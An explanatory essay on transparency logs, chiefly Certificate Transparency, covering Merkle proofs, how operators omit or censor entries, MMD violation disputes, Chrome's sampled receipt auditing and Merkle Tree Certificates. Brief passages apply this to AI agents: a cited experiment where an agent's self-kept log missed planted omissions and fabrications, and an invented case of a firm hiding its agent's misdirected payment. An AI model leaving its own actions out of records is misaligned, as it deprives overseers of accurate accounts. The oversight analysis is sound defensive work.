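# Omission and Selective Censorship by Transparency Log Operators

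## How does a transparency log work, and where can its operator leave something out?

A transparency log is a public list of entries. Its operator can add to it, but in principle nobody can quietly remove anything. The operator also publishes short cryptographic proofs that let a reader detect an altered or missing old entry. Filippo Valsorda, an engineer who designs and runs such logs, defines one as an append-only, globally consistent list with efficient proofs of inclusion and consistency. The log operator is the organisation that runs the log, holds its signing key and decides what goes in. Logs of this kind now hold website certificates, checksums of software packages and records of firmware builds, and several groups have proposed them for the actions of AI agents. The proofs were designed to detect tampering, but an operator can leave an entry out without tampering with the log.

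### Certificate Transparency and its roles

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. Organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) sign these statements. Browsers trust several hundred CAs, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. In August 2011 attackers used a fraudulent certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known of a breach in its systems for more than a month. *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article by Ben Laurie of Google, reports that later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, and that the true total may never be known because DigiNotar's records were incomplete. Laurie and two colleagues at Google responded with Certificate Transparency. CAs still issue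 certificates as before, but each certificate is also added to a public list, where domain owners can spot certificates they never requested.

In Certificate Transparency, a CA that wants to issue a certificate for example.com first sends a draft of it to one or more logs. Here the CA is the submitter, though anyone may submit. The operator checks that the draft traces back to a CA the log accepts, then returns a receipt called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The receipt is a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay (MMD). The CA embeds the receipt in the finished certificate. The browser is the relying party, the one that acts on the entry. It looks for receipts from at least two logs and rejects the certificate if they are missing.

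Monitors, auditors and witnesses check the log independently of its operator. A monitor downloads every entry and looks for those that matter to it or its customers, such as unexpected certificates for a domain. An auditor checks whether entries with receipts appeared in the log on time and whether the log has only grown. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes an auditor run by Google's Chrome team that tests logs for availability, inclusion and consistency in near real time. A witness checks that the operator's latest periodic summary of the log extends the last one it saw, then countersigns it, but does not evaluate the contents of the entries.

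In practice, browsers do not confirm that a certificate is in the log, though in the idealised version of the scheme they would. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, reviewed the major browsers' policies, tested the software, and found that none asks for proof of inclusion. One reason is efficiency. Another is privacy, since a browser that asks a log about a certificate tells the operator which site its user is visiting. The browser therefore relies on the operator's promise to log the certificate, and somebody else has to find out later whether the operator kept that promise.

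### Two proofs on a tree of four entries

The proofs rest on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A Merkle tree applies the function in layers. Take a log with four entries, e1 to e4:

```
            r
          /   \
        g       h
       / \     / \
      a   b   c   d
      |   |   |   |
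      e1  e2  e3  e4
```

Each hash in the bottom row comes from one entry, so a = H(0, e1), b = H(0, e2) and so on. Each hash above combines the two below it: g = H(1, a, b), h = H(1, c, d), and at the top r = H(1, g, h). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off an interior hash as an entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out this construction in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the revised specification of the protocol. Since r depends on every entry, the operator can commit to the whole list by signing a tree head, or checkpoint, which contains r, the number of entries and the time.

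An inclusion proof shows that one entry sits under a given tree head. A reader who holds e3 and the tree head needs two hashes from the operator, d and g. The reader computes c from e3, then h from c and d, then r from g and h, and compares the result with the signed r. If they match, e3 is in the tree, and the reader did not have to see the other three entries. The size of the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*, an essay on a security blog, calculates that Let's Encrypt, a CA that at the time issued about three million certificates a day, would need a tree about 22 levels deep and proofs of 600 to 700 bytes.

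A consistency proof connects an older tree head to a newer one. If the log had two entries yesterday, its root was g. The operator now sends the hash h, and the reader, who kept g, checks that H(1, g, h) gives today's root r. If the log had three entries yesterday, its root was q = H(1, g, c), and a reader who kept only q cannot extract g or c from it. The operator therefore sends c, d and g. The reader first confirms that g and c produce q, then computes h from c and d, and r from g and h. Both calculations use the same g and c, so the first three entries must be the same in both trees.

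Suppose the operator replaces e2 with something harmless. Hash b changes, which changes g and therefore r. A reader who kept the old g will ask for a proof connecting it to the new root, and the operator cannot construct one without breaking the hash function. The operator can still sign the new tree, but it will then have signed two tree heads that no proof can connect.

### What the proofs leave open

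That is a strong guarantee about the list's past, provided somebody kept an earlier tree head and checks against it. But if the operator had thrown away a fifth entry before building the tree, every hash above would be the same, and the four-entry tree would still be valid.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states the same point as a small theorem. It compares a world where an agent did only what its log lists with one where the agent also did something forbidden and the party under audit left that action out. The signed entries and checkpoints are identical in both worlds, so a reader can't tell the worlds apart by testing signatures and checkpoints. The paper also cites an experiment in which detection depended on who did the recording. The software that ran an agent kept a log about itself, and a hash chain over that log (a simpler relative of the Merkle tree) flagged none of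 the 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters had planted. A log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Monitors face a lesser version of this limit. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned all the matches, so a domain owner who asks for every entry about example.com cannot trust the answer to be complete. Monitors therefore download the whole log and search it themselves. A full copy shows them only that an entry is absent, and they still need some reason to think it should be there.

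The reason to submit a record has to come from outside the tree. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) observes that a log can carry the records an assessment needs once an application supplies rules on what people must submit. Certificate Transparency has such a rule, and browsers enforce it by rejecting certificates that carry no receipts. A CA can still keep a certificate out of every log, but those browsers will not accept it.

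The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software Trillian, defines the aim of a log as ensuring that any claim an honest party believes will eventually reach an honest party able to verify it. This definition covers claims that have an effect only if someone believes them, such as certificates. It doesn't cover payments, because the money moves whether or not anyone consults a log. Transparency.dev argues that nobody needs to trust an operator once readers have verified inclusion, append-only growth and a common view. That argument holds only for entries the log accepted, because an operator that rejected an inconvenient submission would still pass all three checks.

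### Four points where an entry can drop out

Between an event and the person who should read about it, an entry can go missing in four places.

A record may never reach the log because nobody submitted it. The operator need not do anything for this to happen, and may not even know about it. This can easily happen with AI agents. Figuera (2026) complains in *Notarized Agents* that traces of what an agent did usually come from the agent's own software or from the infrastructure of the firm running it, so the party under scrutiny writes the record. Figuera proposes that the service an agent calls, such as a payment provider, sign its own account of the call and publish it.

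Next, the operator can refuse a submission, either by declining it or by not answering, and issue no receipt. Operators need some freedom to do this. Trillian's *Transparent Logging* points out that a log open to everybody lets strangers write data that nobody can later delete, which is a good argument for strict admission criteria. The same guide notes that open submission reassures readers that nobody filtered the content before it reached the log. The specifications leave the balance largely to the operator. Laurie and colleagues say a log should accept submissions that meet its criteria, but they let the operator decide whether to accept certificates with certain defects, and they allow temporary rejections as a defence against flooding. The IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026), a standard that extends the model to signed statements about supply chains, likewise has the operator check each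 statement against a policy before recording it.

A log can also issue a receipt for an entry and then add the entry late or never. This breaks the log's promise, and it is possible only because logs issue receipts before they add entries. Laurie's team first planned to give CAs a proof of inclusion immediately. But a reliable log keeps copies in several places and must synchronise them before it can assign an entry a position, which could take hours or days in a bad outage. CAs would not accept the wait, so they got a signed promise instead. The log typically has 24 hours to keep it, a limit called the maximum merge delay. Chrome sets the limit at one minute for logs of a newer design, which Let's Encrypt (2025) describes as eliminating the delay altogether. Browser makers are also preparing a successor, Merkle Tree Certificates, which combines the certificate with its logging. Ristić (2026)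 reports in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that Google plans to have these in production by the end of 2027.

A log can refuse submissions without breaking its promise to include the ones it accepts. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, reported that heavy traffic, a badly tuned database and a software bug caused a certificate log to reject most submissions for half an hour. The log still added every accepted submission within its 60-second limit.

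Finally, the operator may include the entry but hide it from some readers. One way is a split view, in which different readers see different versions of the log. In an example from Educated Guesswork, an attacker holds a false certificate for example.com. The attacker's victim sees a list that includes the certificate, the domain's real owner sees a list without it, and neither notices a problem. Each version can have its own valid tree and proofs, so readers can detect the deception only by comparing tree heads, which witnesses can help with up to a point. More crudely, the operator can stop answering certain readers. Laurie and colleagues tell monitors to treat entries that stay unavailable for an extended period as misbehaviour, but a reader who got no answer has little evidence to show anyone else.

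### Censorship and collusion

An operator may omit an entry to censor a submitter who wants it included, or may collude with the submitter to hide it from a third party. The log looks the same to a reader in both cases.

A censored submitter has good reason to complain, and it knows what it sent and when. If it holds a receipt, it can produce the operator's signed promise, which anyone can check against the log, but if the operator refused the submission outright, the submitter has only its own account as evidence. Trillian describes an arbiter to whom the submitter can appeal, and who can publicise the fault or stop trusting the log. It also notes that appeals will sometimes come without proof and need human judgement.

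If a CA colludes with the log operator, it will not complain when the operator leaves out a certificate. The second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* describes this case. A malicious CA issues a false certificate for example.com, and a malicious operator signs the receipt but never adds the entry to the log. A browser that trusts the log accepts the certificate because the receipt is valid. The owner of example.com monitors the log but sees no sign of the certificate. The receipt is evidence against the operator, but the CA will not produce it, the owner does not know to ask for it, and the only other copy passed through the browser of the person under attack.

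Treitz and Künnemann confirmed the difference with Tamarin, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. With an honest monitor and honest logs, basic Certificate Transparency always gives enough information to identify the CA at fault. When they dropped the assumption that the logs were honest, Tamarin found an attack after which the monitor could not identify anyone at fault. Requiring receipts from several logs makes the conspiracy larger and harder to arrange, but it still gives the domain owner no evidence to hold.

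| Where the entry drops out | If the submitter wants it in | If the submitter wants it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Never submitted | Arises only through error, or if someone stops the submission on its way | No trace at the log; only a separate record kept by someone else |
| Refused | The submitter knows, but has no signature from the operator | The operator has no need to refuse |
| Receipt issued, entry late or absent | The submitter holds signed evidence and will use it | The submitter stays silent; a relying party may hold a copy of the receipt |
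| Included, but withheld from some readers | The submitter can compare its tree head with those of other readers | Readers must compare tree heads among themselves, without knowing what is missing |

Certificate Transparency handles the cases in the right-hand column better than most systems could, because a false certificate is useless until someone presents it, with its receipts, to a victim's browser. The colluders must therefore give a copy of the evidence to an outsider. Few other kinds of entry have to be disclosed in this way to be useful.

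### An invented example: the misdirected payment

In this invented case, a company sells AI agents and runs the public log of their actions. An agent that handles invoices for the company's largest client sends a payment to the wrong account.

The company's servers host the agent and normally submit its actions to the log, so here the submitter and the log operator are the same firm. The relying parties are the company's other customers, who read the log to judge how reliable its agents are, and the client's insurer, which reads it to set a premium. The bank that carried the payment is a second writer, meaning an outside party with an independent record of the same event, because it keeps its own ledger, which the company does not control.

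The company can hide the mistake most easily by never submitting it. No receipt exists, the tree stays valid, and nothing in the log indicates a gap. If the bank also submits a record of each payment it carries, the company can hide the mistake only by refusing the bank's submission, issuing a receipt but leaving the entry out, or including the entry and showing the insurer a version of the log without it. Each option leaves an outsider with some evidence, though a refused bank knows only that it tried to submit the record.

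Much then depends on the client. A client that wants its money back will probably want the error on record, and it can produce its account statements and any receipt it holds. But the client may prefer that its insurer and shareholders not hear about the agent, which gives it the same reason as the company to keep quiet. The remaining parties are the bank, which has no particular reason to read the log, and the supplier, who knows only that the expected payment has not arrived.

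## What does a signed receipt with a deadline prove?

A receipt shows that the operator accepted a particular entry at a stated time. Proving that the entry was never added to the log also requires a later tree head and, usually, a copy of the whole log.

### Why logs sign promises

A log operator can sign a receipt immediately, but an inclusion proof isn't available until the log publishes its next tree. Educated Guesswork calculates that if a log published one tree a day and every certificate had to carry an inclusion proof, a website would wait 12 hours for its certificate on average and a full day at worst. CAs were used to issuing in seconds and would not accept that delay. The owner of a new site might tolerate it, but an owner who had let a live site's certificate expire would be in serious trouble until the next tree came out.

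The receipt is small. In the format that Laurie and colleagues define in RFC 9162, the revised specification, it has four fields:

- the log's identifier
- a timestamp, in milliseconds since the start of 1970
- a slot for extensions, of which the specification defines none
- the log's signature

The receipt's signature covers the certificate, although the receipt does not contain it. The log signs the timestamp, a hash of the issuing CA's public key, the contents of the certificate and any extensions. Anyone checking the signature therefore needs the certificate as well as the receipt, and must first remove the receipts from the certificate, because they were not there when the log signed. The hash of the CA's key stops anyone from attaching the receipt to an identical-looking certificate from a different CA.

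The receipt does not give the entry's position in the list, since the operator may not have assigned one yet. It also does not give a deadline, which comes from the log's maximum merge delay (MMD). The operator must set the MMD before the log opens and cannot change it later. RFC 9162 deliberately sets no upper limit on the MMD, so the usual 24 hours comes from browser policy.

Both RFC 6962, the original specification from 2013, and RFC 9162 require the operator to meet this deadline. Under RFC 9162, the operator must give the entry a position, compute the new root and sign it within that time. RFC 9162 doesn't list publishing the result, and people who run and watch logs have argued about this omission.

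### How to prove a broken promise

Take the four-entry tree from earlier, with entries e1 to e4 and root r, and suppose the log has a 24-hour limit. The operator issues a receipt for a fifth entry, e5, at noon on Monday. At three o'clock on Tuesday afternoon it signs a tree head with size four and root r. Someone who holds the receipt can now prove the breach:

1. Check the receipt's signature, using the certificate and the log's public key. This establishes that the operator accepted e5 at time t, noon on Monday.
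2. Obtain a signed tree head whose timestamp is later than t plus the MMD. The one from Tuesday afternoon is three hours past the deadline.
3. Download every entry that the tree head covers, hash them all and compare the result with r. If they match, this is the list the operator signed, because nobody can feasibly find another list of four entries with the same root.
4. Construct the entry that the receipt describes and search the list for it. It isn't there.

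Anyone with the log's public key can repeat these steps. Adding e5 on Wednesday does not invalidate the proof, because the operator's signature shows that e5 was absent on Tuesday afternoon. An older entry for the same certificate does not satisfy the receipt either. The timestamp is part of the entry, so an operator that issues two receipts with different times for one certificate must add two entries.

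Step 3 needs the most data. In a log with 68 million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 27 hashes, less than 900 bytes in all, but a proof of absence needs all 68 million entries. RFC 9162 defines short proofs for inclusion and consistency but none for absence. A transparency log adds entries at the end as it processes them, so e5 might be anywhere. The timestamps don't narrow the search, because RFC 9162 does not require entries to be in strict time order. If the log sorted its entries, by hash for instance, two neighbouring entries would be enough to prove absence, one just before the place where e5 belongs and the other just after it. A receipt that fixed the entry's position would also allow a short proof, which would show that something else occupies that position.

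A monitor that already keeps a full copy of the log can carry out step 3 with little extra work. Receipts for missing entries are much harder to obtain, and few parties collect them.

### Why silence is weaker evidence

Asking the log for an inclusion proof takes much less work. A failure to supply one is evidence that the log is not working correctly, as noted in the original specification by Laurie and colleagues. But the person who receives an error message has no signature to show anyone else, and could have made the message up.

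The cause may also be innocent. RFC 9162 allows for logs with several front-end machines, some of which may not yet have the latest tree head. Networks fail too. Joyce (2018) started the mailing-list discussion *Maximum Merge Delay* after an outage at a log run by DigiCert, a large CA. A DigiCert representative replied that some monitors had seen the log down for more than 24 hours while others had not. Requests to download the tree had jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000. If an operator blocks a client for making that many requests, the client sees the same thing as it would if the operator were deliberately withholding information from it.

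### Who sets the clock?

That discussion was mainly about what has to happen before the deadline. Kat Joyce, then at Google, described an operator that accepts a certificate at 0:00, signs a tree head covering it at 23:59, and keeps the tree head private until 47:58. The tree head is just under 24 hours old when published. The operator has signed in time and published nothing too old, but the public has waited almost two days. The later RFC 9162 accepts this delay and states that an attacker can use a false certificate for up to twice the MMD before anyone can audit it.

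Joyce wanted the rule to require publication within the MMD. Otherwise, an operator that had been offline could sign a tree head afterwards and backdate it. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, agreed that a tree head published after the deadline should count as a violation whatever its timestamp, because nobody can verify that the operator logged the certificate until the tree head is published.

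The operator writes both timestamps, which is a weak point in the four-step proof. If it publishes only tree heads dated before the deadline, step 2 fails. RFC 9162 limits this by requiring each tree head to have a later timestamp than the last and forbidding a log to serve one older than the MMD. But a reader can detect a stale tree head only by checking another clock, whose reading the operator has not signed.

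A dishonest operator can also choose the receipt's timestamp. Educated Guesswork points out that a CA colluding with enough logs can always make a false certificate look recent. The deadline will then still be in the future when the victim's browser sees the receipt, so even a browser that checked everything would have to trust the promise. Proof that the promise was broken can only come after the attacker has used the certificate.

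### Sabre 2025h1, October 2024

In practice most of the timestamps are honest, and they have caught operators out. On 21 October 2024 Ayer wrote to Sectigo, a CA that also runs logs, about its log Sabre 2025h1. The message, which opens Ayer (2024), *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, compares the timestamp of entry 68595972 with that of the signed tree head "at that size":

```
tree head   1729525724217 ms   21 October 2024, 15:48:44 UTC
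entry       1729425110336 ms   20 October 2024, 11:51:50 UTC
gap             100613881 ms   27.95 hours
allowed          86400000 ms   24 hours
```

Logs number their entries from zero, so the last entry in a tree of 68,595,972 entries is entry 68595971. Entry 68595972 was still not in the tree almost four hours after the deadline.

Lateness has a short proof, unlike absence. Once the entry appears in the log, a reader can prove it was late by showing its position and a signed tree head, dated after the deadline, for a tree too small to include it. This doesn't require downloading 68 million entries. It only works if the entry eventually appears, so it doesn't help when the operator has dropped an entry permanently.

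Ayer's monitor had detected the problem about 18 hours earlier, when the delay was around 26 hours, and Chrome's checks had also found it. Sectigo learned of it from Ayer's email. Its staff were recording the relevant measurements but had no effective alerts on them. They identified the database as the bottleneck. Let's Encrypt stopped sending certificates to the log. Sectigo then blocked all submissions at about 17:10 UTC that day and reopened the log roughly 39 hours later, with the backlog cleared. By the end of the month, delays had climbed back to about 13.5 hours.

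The evidence in this case was an entry's timestamp together with a tree head. Nobody produced a receipt, and Sectigo did not dispute the evidence.

### The dispute of May 2026

Another operator did dispute evidence of this kind. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, reported entries with suspicious timestamps in a log that was awaiting approval from Chrome. The operator replied that it had never returned receipts for them. Chrome's policy requires a log to include, within the MMD, a certificate "for which an SCT has been issued", so without a receipt the log had arguably broken no promise.

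Philippe Boneff replied to Ayer on the same mailing list with the evidence as he understood it. Entry 58472862 had a timestamp more than one MMD earlier than entry 58472861, the entry immediately before it. Any tree that contains entry 58472862 must also contain entry 58472861, and the specification forbids an operator to date a tree head earlier than the latest entry timestamp in the tree. By the log's own timestamps, entry 58472862 therefore joined the tree after its deadline.

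Ayer argued that a signed tree head can prove a violation even if nobody has seen a receipt. RFC 6962 repeatedly describes a timestamped entry as corresponding to a receipt, so an operator that signs a tree head over such an entry is asserting that the receipt exists. The log's signature on the tree head should therefore count as much as its signature on the receipt.

Ayer's second argument concerned backdating. When Chrome distrusts a CA, it can keep accepting the CA's older certificates while rejecting new ones, a restriction called SCTNotAfter. It judges a certificate's age by the earliest receipt timestamp in it. A distrusted CA could escape the restriction if a cooperating log gave it backdated receipts. Auditors can currently detect any receipt backdated by more than the MMD, because its log entry has a much older date than the entries around it. If auditors had to produce the receipt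 itself, they would probably never obtain the evidence, because the log could give a different receipt to anyone else who submitted the same certificate. Auditors could compare entries across logs, but Ayer considers this harder, not always possible and easier to dispute.

Boneff agreed with part of this. He wrote that a log that signs a tree head does assert that it can issue receipts for every entry the tree head covers, but he did not think the same reasoning applied to the timestamps. The logs in question add an entry to the tree before they issue its receipt, so he thought a missing entry was closer to an availability problem than to an MMD violation in the original sense. He was still wary of abolishing the MMD for these logs, because it is hard to make an entry available everywhere at once.

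Boneff is right that the software could have stamped a submission, stalled, and added the entry much later without ever sending a receipt, in which case nobody relied on a late entry. But only the operator knows whether it sent one. A rule against collusion between operators and CAs cannot depend on the operator's account, which seems a good reason to prefer Ayer's reading, even though it would sometimes record a harmless stall as a violation. Ayer was not asking for a heavy penalty. The delay was short, the operator had already made changes, and he did not think Chrome should reject the log.

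Even on Ayer's reading, a log can backdate a receipt by less than its MMD without standing out. The MMD is 24 hours for some logs and one minute for logs of the newer design.

### Adding the entry before issuing the receipt

An operator can avoid most of these arguments by having the log return the receipt only after it has timestamped the submission, added it to the tree, and signed and stored the new tree head. Sunlight, which Valsorda developed, works this way. It runs many of the newer static logs, which publish their contents as fixed files that readers download. TesseraCT, another log program, does the same as long as the operator leaves on its publication awaiter, which holds the receipt until the log has published a tree head that covers the entry. According to Boneff, logs built on the older Trillian software returned receipts without waiting.

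Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* recommends that all logs include a certificate before issuing its receipt, and advises operators not to switch the awaiter off. A log that issues receipts first can accept certificates faster than it merges them, as Sabre did, or lose some of them. Ayer attributes a substantial share of the recorded failures to issuing receipts first. If inclusion comes first, an overloaded log has to slow its submitters down. A crash partway through may leave an entry in the tree without a receipt, which does little harm. In the older design, a crash can leave a submitter with a receipt for a certificate that isn't in the tree.

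This protects against accidents much better than against a dishonest operator. The receipt has the same fields in either design, so a browser can't tell from it which step came first. An operator holds its own signing key, so it can change the software or sign a receipt without it. To the browser, a receipt from a static log is still a promise, with a much shorter deadline.

### Asking for the proof itself

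A relying party can do without the promise only if it requires an inclusion proof, as some software systems already do. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around Rekor, a public log of software signatures. The service signs a packaged program, records the signature in Rekor and attaches the inclusion proof to the package. Before the program can run, the receiving system checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof, and rejects the package if any check fails. Entries typically appeared in Rekor about 12 minutes after submission. A team releasing software can usually wait that long, which is one reason requiring inclusion proofs was easier to adopt for software releases than on the web.

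*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), in its July 2026 draft, applies the same principle to websites. At present, a CA certifies a statement and then sends it to outside logs. Under the draft, each CA keeps its own log and certifies a statement by adding it there. The CA then signs the new state of the log and sends it to cosigners, which act as witnesses. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a full copy of the log. The finished certificate contains the certified information, an inclusion proof and enough signatures on the log's state to satisfy the browser. It contains no receipts, and the CA releases it only after the entry is in the log and the cosigners have signed.

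The wait that CAs once rejected has therefore returned, though it is much shorter, and the draft acknowledges that requiring a mirror's signature may lengthen it. The tradeoff changed because signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are large. An ML-DSA-44 signature, one of the smaller options in the draft, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a compact signature today. At that size, the CA's signature and two receipts would add 7,260 bytes to every certificate. An inclusion proof is far smaller, and browsers that already have recent tree hashes can accept a certificate with a proof and no signatures.

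The new certificates are close to deployment. Google (2026) announced in February that Chrome would develop them and had no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, invited existing CAs and log operators to apply from July to have test cosigners included in Chrome. In December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) set a target of very early 2027 for availability, well before the end-of-2027 date reported earlier. Compatibility tests have begun, and most other major browsers have announced support. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare intends to issue these certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four of the programmes that decide which CAs browsers and devices trust. Let's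 Encrypt (2026) has secured more than €1 million to develop its own service through the end of 2027.

Once browsers require these certificates, a CA and a log can no longer deceive them with a receipt for an entry that they never add, because a valid certificate needs proof that the entry is in the log. A CA might still add an entry and refuse to show it to monitors. Benjamin and colleagues say that a browser that requires a mirror's signature will accept only entries the mirror has copied. Without a mirror, monitors can still see that the numbered list has an entry they cannot read, and browser makers can revoke the certificate with that number.

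### Refusal remains

A system of signed receipts does not oblige an operator to accept an entry in the first place. The new certificate logs have no public submission interface and contain only what the CA chose to add. This does little harm for certificates, because a certificate outside the log is useless to an attacker.

Including records before signing receipts has a drawback for records other than certificates. An operator that signs first and then falls behind leaves signed evidence against itself, as Sectigo did. An operator that includes first and falls behind turns submissions away, as Valsorda's log did in August 2026, and it can do the same to a submission it dislikes. This matters less for certificates because most CAs can take a rejected one to another log.

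The bank in the misdirected payment example may have only one log to send its record to. If the log's operator adds entries to the log before replying, the bank is left with either a proof of inclusion or an unanswered request, and the money has moved in both cases.

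## Who checks that promised entries appear, and how likely is a missing one to be caught?

An operator that issues a receipt and then omits the entry will be caught only if someone who holds the receipt checks it against the log. Monitors have every entry in the log but none of the receipts, so they don't know to look for a certificate that was never added. When a CA colludes with the operator, the domain's owner has no receipt either, and the CA doesn't report the omission.

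Browsers are the only participants that reliably come across receipts in use, as Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues at Google observe in *SoK* (2022), their survey of the problem. A browser can't simply ask the log for an inclusion proof, because its requests would gradually reveal much of the user's browsing history to the operator.

A browser also cannot keep its own copy of the logs and search it privately. Meiklejohn and colleagues counted 5.8 billion certificates in the active logs in early 2022. A list of their hashes alone would take up 185.6 GB.

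SCT auditing means checking receipts, technically called signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), against the log. Chrome does this for a small sample of connections, and it asks Google instead of the log's operator.

### How Chrome audits a receipt

Chrome's auditing started with volunteers. Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, proposed that users who already shared browsing data with Google for security purposes also send it a sample of the certificates and receipts they encountered. Google would look for the entries in its own copies of the logs. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about dangerous sites.

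Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, opened a mailing-list discussion in which Joe DeBlasio, of Chrome's Certificate Transparency team, later described the resulting arrangement. It depends on the user's Safe Browsing setting:

- With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing.
- With the default setting, Chrome looks up a small proportion of receipts by partial hash. It sends Google the details only if an entry is missing.
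- With the enhanced setting, Chrome skips the lookup and uploads the certificate, receipts and hostname for a small proportion of connections.

Chrome also ignores certificates from privately installed CAs, such as an employer's. The reporting code in Chromium (2020), the open-source project behind Chrome, turns off auditing in Incognito windows.

The default setting involves the most steps. According to Chrome's developers and the lookup code in Chromium (2021), an audit runs as follows:

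1. Chrome picks one of the certificate's receipts at random and skips it if it is on a list of 1,024 popular ones. A random draw then decides whether to audit it.
2. Chrome waits until the log's maximum merge delay has passed, plus some time for Google to copy the new entries.
3. It computes the hash of the promised log entry and sends Google the first 20 bits, without cookies.
4. Google returns the remaining part of every hash it knows that starts with those 20 bits. It also states how far its copy of each log extends.
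5. Chrome looks for its own hash in the answer. If it finds a match, the audit ends. If Google's copy does not yet reach the receipt's timestamp, Chrome tries again later.
6. If the copy is recent enough and the hash is absent, Chrome uploads the certificate chain, the receipt, the hostname and port, and the time.

The upload gives Google the receipt, which a monitor lacks. Google already has the log's entries and tree heads, so it can then complete the proof of absence described earlier. A default user's browser will send at most three of these reports in its lifetime, and it stops auditing after the third.

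An attacker who controls the victim's network can try to block the audit. The first version of Chrome's system sent each report only once, so a brief blockage was enough to stop it. *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports* (Thompson, 2020) proposed saving reports and resending them if they failed. The current code retries up to 15 times, with five attempts in the first half hour and the rest spread over about five days.

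Tom Ritter found two other weaknesses when DeBlasio published the plan for default users. Under that plan, an error status from Google's server would have ended the audit, and Ritter thought an attacker might be able to trigger the error. Chromium's code now retries after an error. The plan also relied on only 12 bytes of the hash. That was enough to avoid accidental matches, but Ritter pointed out that an attacker could keep generating receipts until one matched a hash Google already had. The current code compares the whole hash.

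### One in 1,000 or one in 10,000?

As of November 2024, Chrome's sampling rate was 1 in 10,000 for both default and enhanced users. That is the rate in its source code, but the public design document for default users gives 1 in 1,000. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, Lehmkuhl (2024) asked the developers which was correct. Chris Thompson, one of the designers, replied that the code was definitive. The team had used 1 in 1,000 in its analysis of how well the lookup protects privacy. Google can change the rate remotely, but Thompson wrote that November that it had not done so.

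Thompson considered this rate adequate. It limited traffic to Google's server, and checks at this rate had caught receipts without entries, most recently during the Sabre 2025h1 delays of October 2024.

### The chance of catching a missing entry

Suppose an attacker shows a false certificate to n browsers, and each audits it with probability p. One browser fails to audit it with probability 1 − p. If the browsers choose independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one audit takes place is therefore

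1 − (1 − p)^n

Treitz and Künnemann give the same formula for the risk an attacker runs. The two sampling rates produce very different results:

| Exposures (n) | Chance of an audit at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of an audit at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

At the actual rate, an attacker reaches even odds of an audit after about 6,900 exposures, and a 95% chance after about 30,000.

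The independence assumption fails when one person visits the same site repeatedly. Stark and Thompson chose a design in which Chrome stores its decision about a certificate, including a decision not to audit it. A default user can get another chance of an audit if Chrome picks a different receipt from the same certificate, but a certificate usually has only two or three receipts. Lehmkuhl understood that the decision is stored until the browser restarts, and Thompson did not dispute this.

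Suppose a user connects to a webmail site 50 times a day for a month, and an attacker intercepts every connection with the same false certificate. With n = 1,500, the formula gives a 14% chance of an audit. But if the certificate has two receipts and the user restarts Chrome every day, there are at most 60 separate draws, and the chance is at most 0.6%. So n should count people, or at most browser sessions, rather than connections.

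An estimate of the chance of an audit should also count only people whose browsers take part. Chrome had about 65% of users when Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote, so about 6,500 of 10,000 victims chosen at random would be using it. That reduces the chance of an audit from 63% to 48%, even if all 6,500 have Safe Browsing on. Stark and Thompson warned that, instead of choosing victims at random, an attacker could watch a target's traffic beforehand to work out whether the target was sending reports, and attack only people who weren't.

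The system therefore offers almost no protection against an attack on a few people. DeBlasio wrote to Lehmkuhl that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works for spotting unintended faults. To have an even chance of catching an attack on ten people, Chrome would have to audit about one exposure in 15, roughly 670 times as many as it does. The Sabre delays were much easier to detect, because visitors to any of the affected sites could produce a report.

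Sampling would be even less useful for the hypothetical misdirected payment. The client and the bank might be the only outsiders with a receipt, so each would have to check its own receipt every time. This would not reduce their privacy, since the operator already knows what they submitted.

### Whom can an audit blame?

A missing entry shows that the log operator broke its promise, but does not by itself show that the CA issued a false certificate. Treitz and Künnemann studied when the participants in Certificate Transparency have enough evidence to identify everyone at fault.

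They described each participant's permitted steps as rules for Tamarin, the protocol-checking program. The attacker in their model controls the network and can read, block and replace messages, but cannot forge signatures or break hash functions. CAs, logs and monitors may all be corrupt. They want to protect authenticity, which means that whenever a browser accepts a certificate, the CA has checked the information in it. A corrupt CA can violate this, so they ask whether the system can hold the violator accountable.

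Accountability here means that whenever authenticity fails, the evidence must identify every party whose misconduct caused the failure and nobody else. If the evidence implicates nobody, authenticity must have held. The model also distinguishes parties that could only carry out an attack together, which share the blame, from parties that each caused a violation independently.

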